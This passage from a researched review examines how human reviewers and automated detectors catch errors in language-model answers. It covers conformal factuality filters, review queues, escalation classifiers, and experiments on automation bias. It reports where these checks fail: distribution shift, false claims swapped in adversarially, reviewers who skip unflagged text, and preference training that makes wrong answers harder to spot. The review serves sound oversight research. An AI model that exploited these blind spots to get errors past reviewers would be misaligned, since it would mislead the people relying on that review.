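Category rules make the most sense where errors are common or serious and detectors miss many of them. Suppose 10 of 100 citations and 9 of 900 other statements are wrong. As before, a check is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 2.5%. One detector catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of true claims. A weaker one has the same false alarm rate but catches only half of the wrong citations, perhaps because the model repeats its invented titles every time.

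| Group of claims | Share wrong | Expected saving per check | Worth $10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All citations | 10% | $40 | Yes |
| Citations the better detector did not flag | 1.2% | $5 | No |
| Citations the weaker detector did not flag | 5.8% | $23 | Yes |
| All other statements | 1% | $4 | No |
| Other statements the better detector flagged | 8.3% | $33 | Yes |

People should check every citation if they are using the weaker detector, but with the better one they can skip the citations it did not flag. A category rule that covers only citations would miss all nine errors in the other statements, so it works best alongside a score.

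The harm from an error can also justify a category rule. The median payment by American lawyers in the database of court decisions described earlier is $3,000. If every false citation led to such a payment, a $10 lookup that catches 80% of them would be worthwhile when more than 0.4% of citations are false. If only one in ten did, the cutoff would be 4%. Category rules are also easy to audit, since an inspector doesn't need to know how a detector works to see whether somebody checked each citation.

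### How conformal factuality sets a threshold

A system that uses scores to choose which answers a person checks needs a threshold, and the cost rule can supply one only if the scores are calibrated. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposes a way to set the threshold that works with any score, even a badly calibrated one, but it requires a set of answers whose claims someone has already checked.

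To prepare this calibration set, the developer collects questions like those the system will receive and has the model answer them. A program splits each answer into claims and scores each claim for confidence. People, or a verifier that the developer trusts, then label every claim true or false.

The next step is to find the highest confidence score among the false claims in each answer. Suppose the biography of the invented glaciologist Marta Hellberg has scores of 0.95 for her job, 0.80 for her team, 0.70 for her birth year and 0.60 for her prize. Only the birth year is wrong, so the value for this answer is 0.70. Removing every claim that scores 0.70 or less would eliminate the error, but also the true claim about the prize. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible value, because it needs no filtering.

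The developer then sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where n is the number of calibration answers, α is the share of answers that may still contain an error, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 answers and a 10% target, k is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest value. For each new answer, the system releases only the claims that score above it. If the threshold were 0.85, the only claim left in Hellberg's biography would be that she is a Swedish glaciologist.

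The method works even though the new answer's own value is unknown, since nobody has labelled its claims. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the answer's value is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks when grouped with the 99 others. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case, the answer's most confident false claim scores no higher than the threshold, so the filter removes every false claim.

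The argument holds even if the score is useless. A bad score gives some false claims very high confidence, which raises the threshold until the filter removes almost everything. The strictest possible target depends on the calibration set's size, n, because α can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). A 5% target needs at least 19 checked answers, and a 1% target needs at least 99.

In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests on GPT-4, the method raised the share of answers without errors from 30% to 80% for biographies, from 78% to 93% for real search questions and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims. A system could instead send the claims that the filter would delete to human reviewers, and the share of such claims would determine how much work the reviewers have.

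### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to whole answers and is an average over all questions. At a 10% target error rate, about nine answers in ten should contain no false claim. That share can vary by subject, and the guarantee can't be used to judge a particular answer. An answer with no claims left counts as a success.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) shows how much the empty answers affect the results. Rehman and Yeh tested the method on systems that search up to three times, using earlier results to write the next query. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini each answered 60 questions from three datasets. Rehman and Yeh calibrated the filter on half of the questions, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. At a 5% target, 95.8% to 97.2% of filtered answers had no unsupported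 claims, compared with 56% to 76% without the filter. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and 10% to 51% of answers had any claims left.

In the combination of model and dataset with the most empty answers, only 9.7% of answers had any claims left. No combination had more than 97.2% of answers free of unsupported claims, so at least 2.8% of all answers in this one must have contained an unsupported claim. Empty answers can't contain one, so at least about 29% of the answers that still had claims (2.8 out of 9.7) included an unsupported claim, despite the system's nominal 95% guarantee.

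The small calibration set explains some of the loss. With 30 answers and a 5% target, k is 30, so the threshold is the highest value in the set. A single false claim with a high score can then determine how much the filter removes from every later answer. The score was also poorly suited to separating true claims from false ones. It measured how similar a claim was to a retrieved document and how similar that document was to the question, and a false claim can be just as close to the topic as a true one. The labels are also weak because each model judged the claims in its own answers.

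### When new answers differ from the calibration answers

The proof assumes that new questions and answers resemble the calibration ones. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke this assumption by calibrating the filter on claims from GPT-4 and applying it to answers from small open models. The share of answers without errors could then fall below the target, and the drop was large on mathematics problems. A developer who switches to a new model should therefore collect and label new calibration answers.

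Chen and colleagues also replaced between 10% and 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The share of error-free answers dropped sharply, again below the target. When false replacements made up a quarter of the claims in both the calibration and test answers, the filter met its target but left many more answers empty. It still missed the target if the calibration answers contained too few replacements, and nobody running a real system would know the right proportion in advance.

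*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* found that a small model trained to judge whether a document supports a claim scored claims as well as much larger language models did, which is encouraging for developers with little computing power. The small model reportedly reduced computation by a factor of over 100, although the paper's own estimates imply a factor of about 30 relative to a single call to the language model used for comparison.

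Removing claims can also leave awkward text, so some systems have a language model rewrite what remains. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that rewriting can bring invented claims back. The guarantee covers the claims that passed the filter, not the rewritten text.

### Thresholds that adapt to the question

When easy and hard questions share a single threshold, the share of answers free of errors can vary by subject. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) tested a shared threshold on Mistral 7B's answers about eight kinds of subject, with 300 answers for each kind. The target was for 80% of answers to be free of errors, but the result was 86% for inventions and only 73% for landmarks. For Gemma 3 12B's answers about artworks, it was only 65%.

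Their remedy uses a small neural network to predict from the question how strict the threshold has to be. The system adjusts every score by this prediction, then calibrates a shared threshold on separate data. The overall guarantee still holds, and the figures for Mistral moved to 81% for inventions and 79% for landmarks. But adapting the threshold mainly shifted the loss of correct claims from one subject to another, and both versions removed about 82% of them.

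Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, kept far more. On medical questions with a target of 90% of answers free of errors, their method retained 50% of claims, compared with 31% for an earlier adaptive method and 2% for the original one. It sets a separate threshold for each group of questions and combines scores from three large language models. It also considers the claims together, by sorting them from most to least confident and multiplying their probabilities until the product falls below the threshold. If three claims have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, the running products are 0.99, 0.96 and 0.86, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first two. (The full method also makes a random choice about the claim at the boundary.)

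The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the new rule and how much from the scores. The earlier adaptive method scored claims by agreement among samples, while the new one used scores from three models of about 70 billion parameters or more. Noh and colleagues found that the filter kept more claims when it combined several models' scores than when it used a single model's. Their method did less well on a set of expert questions, where it kept 15% of claims at the same target.

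Even with separate thresholds for each group, the calibration questions still need to resemble the test questions. When Noh and colleagues calibrated on easier medical questions and tested on harder ones, the share of error-free answers fell to between 82% and 88%, depending on the group. Giving more weight to the calibration questions that resembled the test questions raised that share to between 89% and 94%, but in the middle group the share of claims kept dropped from 55% to 27%.

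*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) describes a system that draws many answers to a question and uses an adaptive threshold to keep a set that should include at least one right answer. In a simulation, the system set looser thresholds for hard questions than for easy ones, so the sets for both included a right answer about as often. A reviewer could use such a set as a shortlist, but it is not safe to release unchecked because it may also contain wrong answers.

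### Choosing what to check when time is short

Conformal factuality fixes the error rate and lets the number of removed claims vary. Many organizations face the opposite problem, because they have a fixed number of reviewers. With a review budget, the natural approach is to rank answers by expected saving per unit of cost and check from the top down. Park and colleagues tested a version of this. They rank answers by

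risk × ease of correction × harm ÷ cost of review

Ease of correction replaces r in the cost rule. An altered figure is easy to correct if the right one is in the cited table. An answer that applies a result too broadly is harder to correct, because the evidence may not show what the answer should have said.

The test used 720 constructed answers, based on 60 facts from financial reports and 60 from scientific papers. Half of the answers were wrong in a known way. With a review budget of 20%, a reviewer could check 144 answers, so at least 216 of the 360 wrong ones (60%) had to go unreviewed. Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, practically the same as the 60.0% left by ranking by review value.

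The rankings reached different errors. Park and colleagues counted a reviewed error as repaired only if fixed rules could correct it from the evidence. After these repairs, 88.1% of the wrong answers were still exposed when the queue used risk alone (about 43 repaired), compared with 71.6% when it used review value (about 102 repaired).

The table shows what happened to each type of error in one run of the review-value queue.

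| Type of error | Wrong answers | Repairable by the rules | Left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered number | 60 | 60 | 7% |
| Reversed direction | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 60 | 32 | 78% |
| Wrong conclusion | 120 | 0 | 63% |
| Distorted scope | 60 | 0 | 100% |

The queue never reached an answer with a distorted scope, such as one that applies a finding about older patients to all adults, because of the weights Park and colleagues chose. They gave scope errors 0.09 for ease of correction and 2 for harm, a product of 0.18, while an altered number got 1 for both. Even an answer certain to contain a scope error would therefore rank below one with a 0.2 risk of an altered number.

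This would be a poor outcome in a hospital or a court. A reviewer who can't repair an answer can still prevent the harm by withholding it, but withholding earns no credit in the test. When Park and colleagues weighted the unreviewed errors by harm, the review-value queue left 0.67 of the total harm unreviewed, compared with 0.55 for the risk queue.

The size of the improvement also depends on an unusual risk score. The risk queue reached 142 wrong answers, of which only 43 were repairable. About 44% of all the wrong answers were repairable, so 142 chosen at random would have included about 63. The difference between the methods was smaller when a stronger verifier supplied the risk score, with the share still exposed at 0.767 for risk alone and 0.667 for review value.

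Park and colleagues set the weights by hand and used artificial errors. The advantage disappeared when they raised both components of the ease weights by 0.2. The experiment supports the idea that finding an error and preventing its harm are different goals, but a real system would need weights measured on its own reviewers.

### Learning when to escalate

An organization with records of past errors can train a program to decide which answers a person should check. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for content moderation, where a language model judges whether a post breaks a rule. These judgements are about policy rather than fact, but the problem of choosing which ones to send to a person is the same.

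The language model answers yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". A simple classifier then estimates whether the answer is right, using the token probabilities, the model's stated confidence and the two "inconclusive" options. A post marked "inconclusive evidence" can go to a senior moderator, while "inconclusive definition" suggests the policy needs changing. Bachar and colleagues left step-by-step reasoning out of the main results because it made the language model more confident without improving calibration.

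On a set of English texts, with GPT-4o-mini as the moderator, the classifier raised the AUROC for detecting wrong decisions from 0.84 to 0.93. The best simple score was the gap in probability between the two most likely answers. It escalated 331 decisions, while the classifier escalated 148. Bachar and colleagues report that the total cost was $38 with the classifier and $132 with the simple score, which was more than the $127 cost of releasing every decision without review.

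These dollar figures overstate the benefit. The cost formula charges for every error that gets through and also subtracts the same amount for every error that a person sees, so it counts each catch twice. The published accuracy scores imply that the test had 900 decisions, of which 150 were wrong, and that the classifier escalated 105 of the wrong ones and the simple score 117. At about $0.85 per missed error and $0.54 per review, counting each error once gives:

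| Policy | Errors missed | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 150 | 0 | $127 |
| Simple score | 33 | 331 | $207 |
| Classifier | 45 | 148 | $118 |

The classifier still ranks first, but it saves 7% rather than 70% compared with no review. A review costs about 64% as much as an error, so it is worthwhile only when the decision has at least a 64% chance of being wrong. This explains the ranking, because 71% of the decisions that the classifier escalated were wrong, compared with 35% of those that the simple score escalated.

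The formula also assumes that moderators catch every error they see. If they caught 80%, the classifier's total would rise to about $136, more than the cost of releasing everything. The same classifier could save far more in a setting where errors do much more harm than a review costs.

On short videos, the AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.89 for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The classifier also needs labelled decisions for training, and Bachar and colleagues trained and tested it on the same kind of material.

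### Mistakes in testing escalation signals

A signal can do well in a test and still be useless for routing. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes several ways this can happen, mostly from its own experiments. Those experiments escalated questions from a small model to a larger one, but most of the same mistakes are possible when questions go to human reviewers.

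One study used a simplified form of semantic entropy, with ten samples from a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, to decide which school mathematics problems to pass to a 12-billion-parameter one. The AUROC was 0.87 for predicting whether the small model was wrong, but 0.73 for predicting whether escalation would help, meaning that the small model was wrong and the large one right. If a study reports only "AUROC for escalation", readers can't tell which of these was predicted. For human review, the corresponding difference is between the probability that an answer is wrong (p) and the probability that it is wrong and the reviewer would correct it (p × r).

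A signal may also reflect only how hard a question is. On a set of generated arithmetic problems, semantic entropy scored 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs. Pishehvar and colleagues got similar scores, 0.84 and 0.83, without running any model, by multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations in the question. On the school problems, the number of steps in the official solution scored only 0.65, so semantic entropy did add information there.

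Some tests leave little room for a good signal to improve results. On the arithmetic problems, a perfect router would have beaten always using the large model by only 2 percentage points. In a small trial on PopQA, the set of questions mostly about obscure subjects, both models were wrong on 72% of questions. Escalation can't help when both models are wrong, and a human reviewer without a search engine might do no better.

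Computing the signal can cost more than it saves. If a call to the large model costs 12 times as much as a call to the small one, sampling the small model ten times and escalating 56% of questions to the large one costs 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units per question, compared with 12 for sending everything to the large model. With five samples, the total was 11.6, and accuracy was slightly higher than with the large model alone. The cost of sampling matters less for human review, because a person's time usually costs far more than a few extra samples.

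Results from one test may not hold on another. Token confidence scored about 0.43 on the arithmetic problems, which is worse than guessing, and 0.65 on the school problems. A method that looked up similar past questions to predict whether the large model would succeed fell from 0.91 to 0.52. Small trials were even less reliable. Token confidence had scored 0.86 in a pilot with 15 arithmetic problems. Even with 96 problems, drawing new samples for the same questions changed the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.04. If one escalation signal beats another by less than that in a test of that size, the difference could easily be chance.

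## Experiments on whether people catch the errors

Sending a wrong answer to a reviewer prevents harm only if the reviewer notices the error. The chance of this is r in the previous section's cost rule, and the example there assumed that reviewers catch 80% of errors. Researchers can measure r by showing people a mix of right and wrong answers and recording which ones they accept.

### Automation bias

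Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained the bias by how people divide their attention. On that account, a reviewer can miss an error they would easily have recognized if they had looked.

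*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, and showed them a rating for each image that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
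|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got more than half of the images wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But the AI product was fictitious, and its suggestions were ratings, not text, so these figures can't be applied directly to people who review a chatbot's answers. If reviewers catch only 20% of errors instead of 80%, the cutoff in the earlier cost example rises from a 2.5% chance of error to 10%.

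The experiment also doesn't show how accurate the radiologists would have been without any suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without advice. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline, so the advice caused some of their errors.

### Doctors with advice from a language model

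*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, who gave 736 answers first alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also rated whether the sources cited with each answer supported it, and these ratings went with large differences in what they did next:

| When physician and model disagreed | No supporting source | Supporting source |
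|---|---|---|
| Model right: physician adopted its answer | 34% | 77% |
| Model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 92% | 35% |

Suppose a physician and a model disagree on 200 questions, and each is right on 100 of them. At these rates, the physician ends up with 126 right answers when no source seems to support the model and 112 when one does. If the model is right on 150 questions and the physician on the other 50, the figures are 97 and 133. A source that seems to support the model therefore helps when the model is much more reliable than the physician, but it also makes the physician much less likely to reject the model's errors. The source may not cause all of this difference, because a physician who already finds an answer convincing may be more willing to judge that its source supports it.

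*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined the effect of time pressure on medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They made 560 assessments with AI advice after giving their own estimates. The advice moved them across a 25% threshold in 67 cases, from wrong to right in 29 and from right to wrong in 38. The study reports the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%. That is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so experts who had a correct estimate and received wrong advice must have given in to it more often than that.

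Time pressure left the 7% rate unchanged but made the resulting errors larger. The sample was too small and irregular for the planned statistical tests, so this finding is tentative.

Explanations did not protect clinicians from biased AI answers in two other experiments. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a biased answer often kept their first diagnosis or did worse, and reading the model's reasoning did not help. They tended to rate these answers poorly, so some may have noticed a problem without being able to work out the right diagnosis.

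### Highlighting doubtful text

A detector could help reviewers by marking doubtful sentences. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 people in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*. GPT-5 wrote documents about a fictional company and 100 answers based on them, and 63 of the answers contained deliberate errors. Participants had five minutes to read each answer and complete a three-question quiz, and they could open the documents at any time. Each person saw 20 answers in each of four displays, for a total of 960 trials.

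| Display | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| One colour for all doubtful sentences | 84.4% |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Different colours plus written explanations | 86.9% |

All three highlighted displays worked better than plain text. The differences among them could be due to chance, but participants ranked the displays with more information as more useful. They opened the documents about 12 times per 20 answers with two colours and 9 times when explanations were added. The evidence for this drop is weak, but some participants said the explanations saved effort or could replace the documents.

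The highlights came from a detector, also GPT-5, that classified 96.5% of 605 sentences correctly. It flagged all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. Participants could therefore have relied on the highlights almost completely, which would be unsafe with most of the detectors described earlier. Twelve participants are also too few to show how much reviewers differ.

After the main experiment, Kamei and colleagues showed the same people 20 more answers and deliberately gave half of them wrong labels. Quiz accuracy was 78.6% on the mislabeled answers and 90.0% on the rest, although the instructions had warned that highlights could be wrong. Wrong labels may cancel the benefit of highlighting, but the two halves used different questions, which may not have been equally hard.

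Highlights can also mark what seems well supported. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, had models tag the facts in a question that their answers relied on. The highlights helped people with limited time recognize correct answers, but also tended to lead them to accept wrong ones.

People's preferences are a poor guide to which display works. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, showed 208 IBM employees several ways to display factuality scores. Participants preferred the display that coloured every phrase on a scale from red to green. In the first experiment, this display raised trust in the system from 2.6 to 3.3 out of 7, although about half of the displayed answer was false. The experiments recorded participants' ratings but did not record whether anyone caught an error.

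Do and colleagues suggest that the colours helped calibrate trust, because people who first thought the answer accurate lost trust while the others gained it. However, people who start with unusually high or low ratings tend to give more moderate ones the second time, even if the display has no effect.

### Hiding doubtful text

A system could instead remove doubtful text or make it vaguer. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared these options with highlighting. They gave each of 148 participants four ChatGPT biographies in which 43% of the claims were false, and asked whether a statement about each biography's subject was correct. Participants could open the subject's Wikipedia article to check.

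| Display | Right decisions | Opened the article |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 78% | 58% |
| False parts highlighted | 66% | 37% |
| True parts highlighted | 78% | 60% |
| False parts removed | 86% | 59% |
| False parts made vague | 90% | 56% |

Participants who saw the false parts highlighted did significantly worse than those who saw text with the false parts removed or made vague. The difference between the highlighting group and the group that saw the original text could be chance, but the highlighting group's 66% accuracy is still surprisingly low. The highlights came from human labels, so anyone who rejected exactly the highlighted statements would have been right almost every time. The highlighting group also opened the article less often, though this difference wasn't significant either.

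Removing false text made the task easier, since participants could reject a statement just because the biography no longer mentioned it. Do and Geyer also corrected the vague versions by hand, whereas a real detector would miss some false claims and remove some true ones, as the conformal filters in the previous section did. Readers can disregard a mistaken highlight, but they can't recover a true sentence the system has deleted.

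### Confidence labels and warnings

A chatbot can also attach one confidence label to a whole answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer on gardening, physics or medicine. Half of the answer versions were wrong. One gave the starting dose of the blood pressure drug labetalol as 500 mg instead of 100 mg. The researchers assigned high or low confidence labels regardless of whether the answer was right.

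Participants rated accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5, giving right answers an average of 3.78 and wrong answers 3.63. Answers labeled high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those labeled low-confidence 3.62. The arbitrary labels therefore affected ratings as much as whether the answer was right, and neither had much effect. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. The experiment measured first impressions of a screenshot, so people who set out to check an answer might do better.

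People may rate a label as having little influence partly because they are confused about what it means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, who variously took "confidence" to mean the chance that the answer is right, the share of it that is right, or how closely it follows its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so there was no need to check it. In a separate survey of 1,000 users, about 95% said they sometimes verified answers, but only 14 said they always did.

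Warnings can reduce misplaced trust without making people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain text made people less likely to rely on wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. This resembles lowering a detector's threshold, which catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. But in an experiment that Do and Geyer cite, people relied on the model less and judged its answers more accurately when the model itself wrote phrases such as "I'm not sure, but".

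None of these experiments tested training for reviewers. The radiologists' results suggest that expertise helps, but years of reading mammograms are different from a short course on a chatbot's errors.

### Whether a justification helps

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing a model's justification helps people judge its answer. Nineteen students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. Each student made eight judgements in each setting, so the difference is about four judgements out of 152, which is too small to show a clear effect either way.

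To test more models, Zhu and colleagues used language models as judges. They divided the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a judge assesses it correctly without seeing the justification. The score is the judges' accuracy when they see the justification, averaged over the four groups. A judge that accepts every answer therefore scores only 0.5, even if most of the answers are right.

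More accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to recognize. Preference training seemed to contribute. For one model on school mathematics, the judges recognized 72% of the wrong answers in the harder group before preference training and 60% after it. A more accurate model's remaining errors may also be on harder problems, where they would be difficult to judge however the model explained its answers.

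Rewriting the justifications in a different style did not help, and neither did adding well-calibrated expressions of confidence. The two methods that worked both added information. For mathematics, the system compared the justification with other sampled solutions and pointed out inconsistencies. For factual questions, it added the results of an external fact-check.

### Errors in unmarked text

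A flag shows reviewers where to look, but they may also assume that unflagged text is safe. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed this in *U-Lens*, where 18 people could make only five checks per answer. Their system ranks doubtful points by priority and explains what may be wrong with each. The comparison display labeled each sentence's support as low, medium or high.

With U-Lens, people used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on text without errors, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their judgements were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference could be due to chance. U-Lens therefore helped people choose what to check, but it did not clearly improve their judgements.

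In interviews, several participants said they paid less attention to unmarked text. One said of an unmarked sentence containing an error that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another said they did extra work to look for problems the system had missed. Mei and colleagues did not measure how many unmarked errors people overlooked.

A detector can help little, or even do harm, if readers skip the text it leaves unmarked. Suppose a hypothetical text contains 100 errors and a careful reader finds 50 of them without help. A detector flags 60 errors, and the reader confirms 54 of those. If the reader still finds half of the other 40, the total is 74. If the reader skips all unmarked text, the total is 54, only four more than without the detector. If the detector flagged only 50 errors and the reader confirmed the same share, a reader who skipped unmarked text would find 45, five fewer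 than without the detector.

The main experiment by Kamei and colleagues could not reveal this problem because the detector had flagged every faulty sentence. A rule to check everything in a certain category, such as every citation, would give some protection.

### Review with sources at hand

People catch many errors when they compare the text with a source. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on a model's answer, though they still trusted some wrong answers.

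*For the record*, a review of automated clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, so a language model's fluent errors may be harder to spot. Missing information is even harder to spot because the reviewer has to realize that something should be there.

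*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomized trial in which general cardiologists used AMIE, a medical system based on a language model. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. The trial found that they usually identified the hallucinations, and that their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AMIE's help than without it. The 6.5% excludes any hallucinations they did not notice, so the lower number of errors in their final assessments is better evidence that their review worked.

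Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, tested summaries that listed the patient notes they came from. Eight physicians answered questions about heart failure patients. They were 86.7% accurate when they had the summaries as well as the full records and 88.1% accurate with the records alone, a difference that was not significant. When the physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. The result shows that these summaries were accurate enough to use, but it doesn't show whether the physicians would have caught a false one, because the researchers planted no errors.

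The effort required also affects whether people check an output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. One chatbot user interviewed by Warren and colleagues admitted to skipping the sources when in a rush, and participants in that study preferred to see the relevant excerpt next to the claim. The physicians in the heart failure study had to scroll to the bottom of each summary to find its references, and they suggested showing the source when they hovered over a reference in the text.
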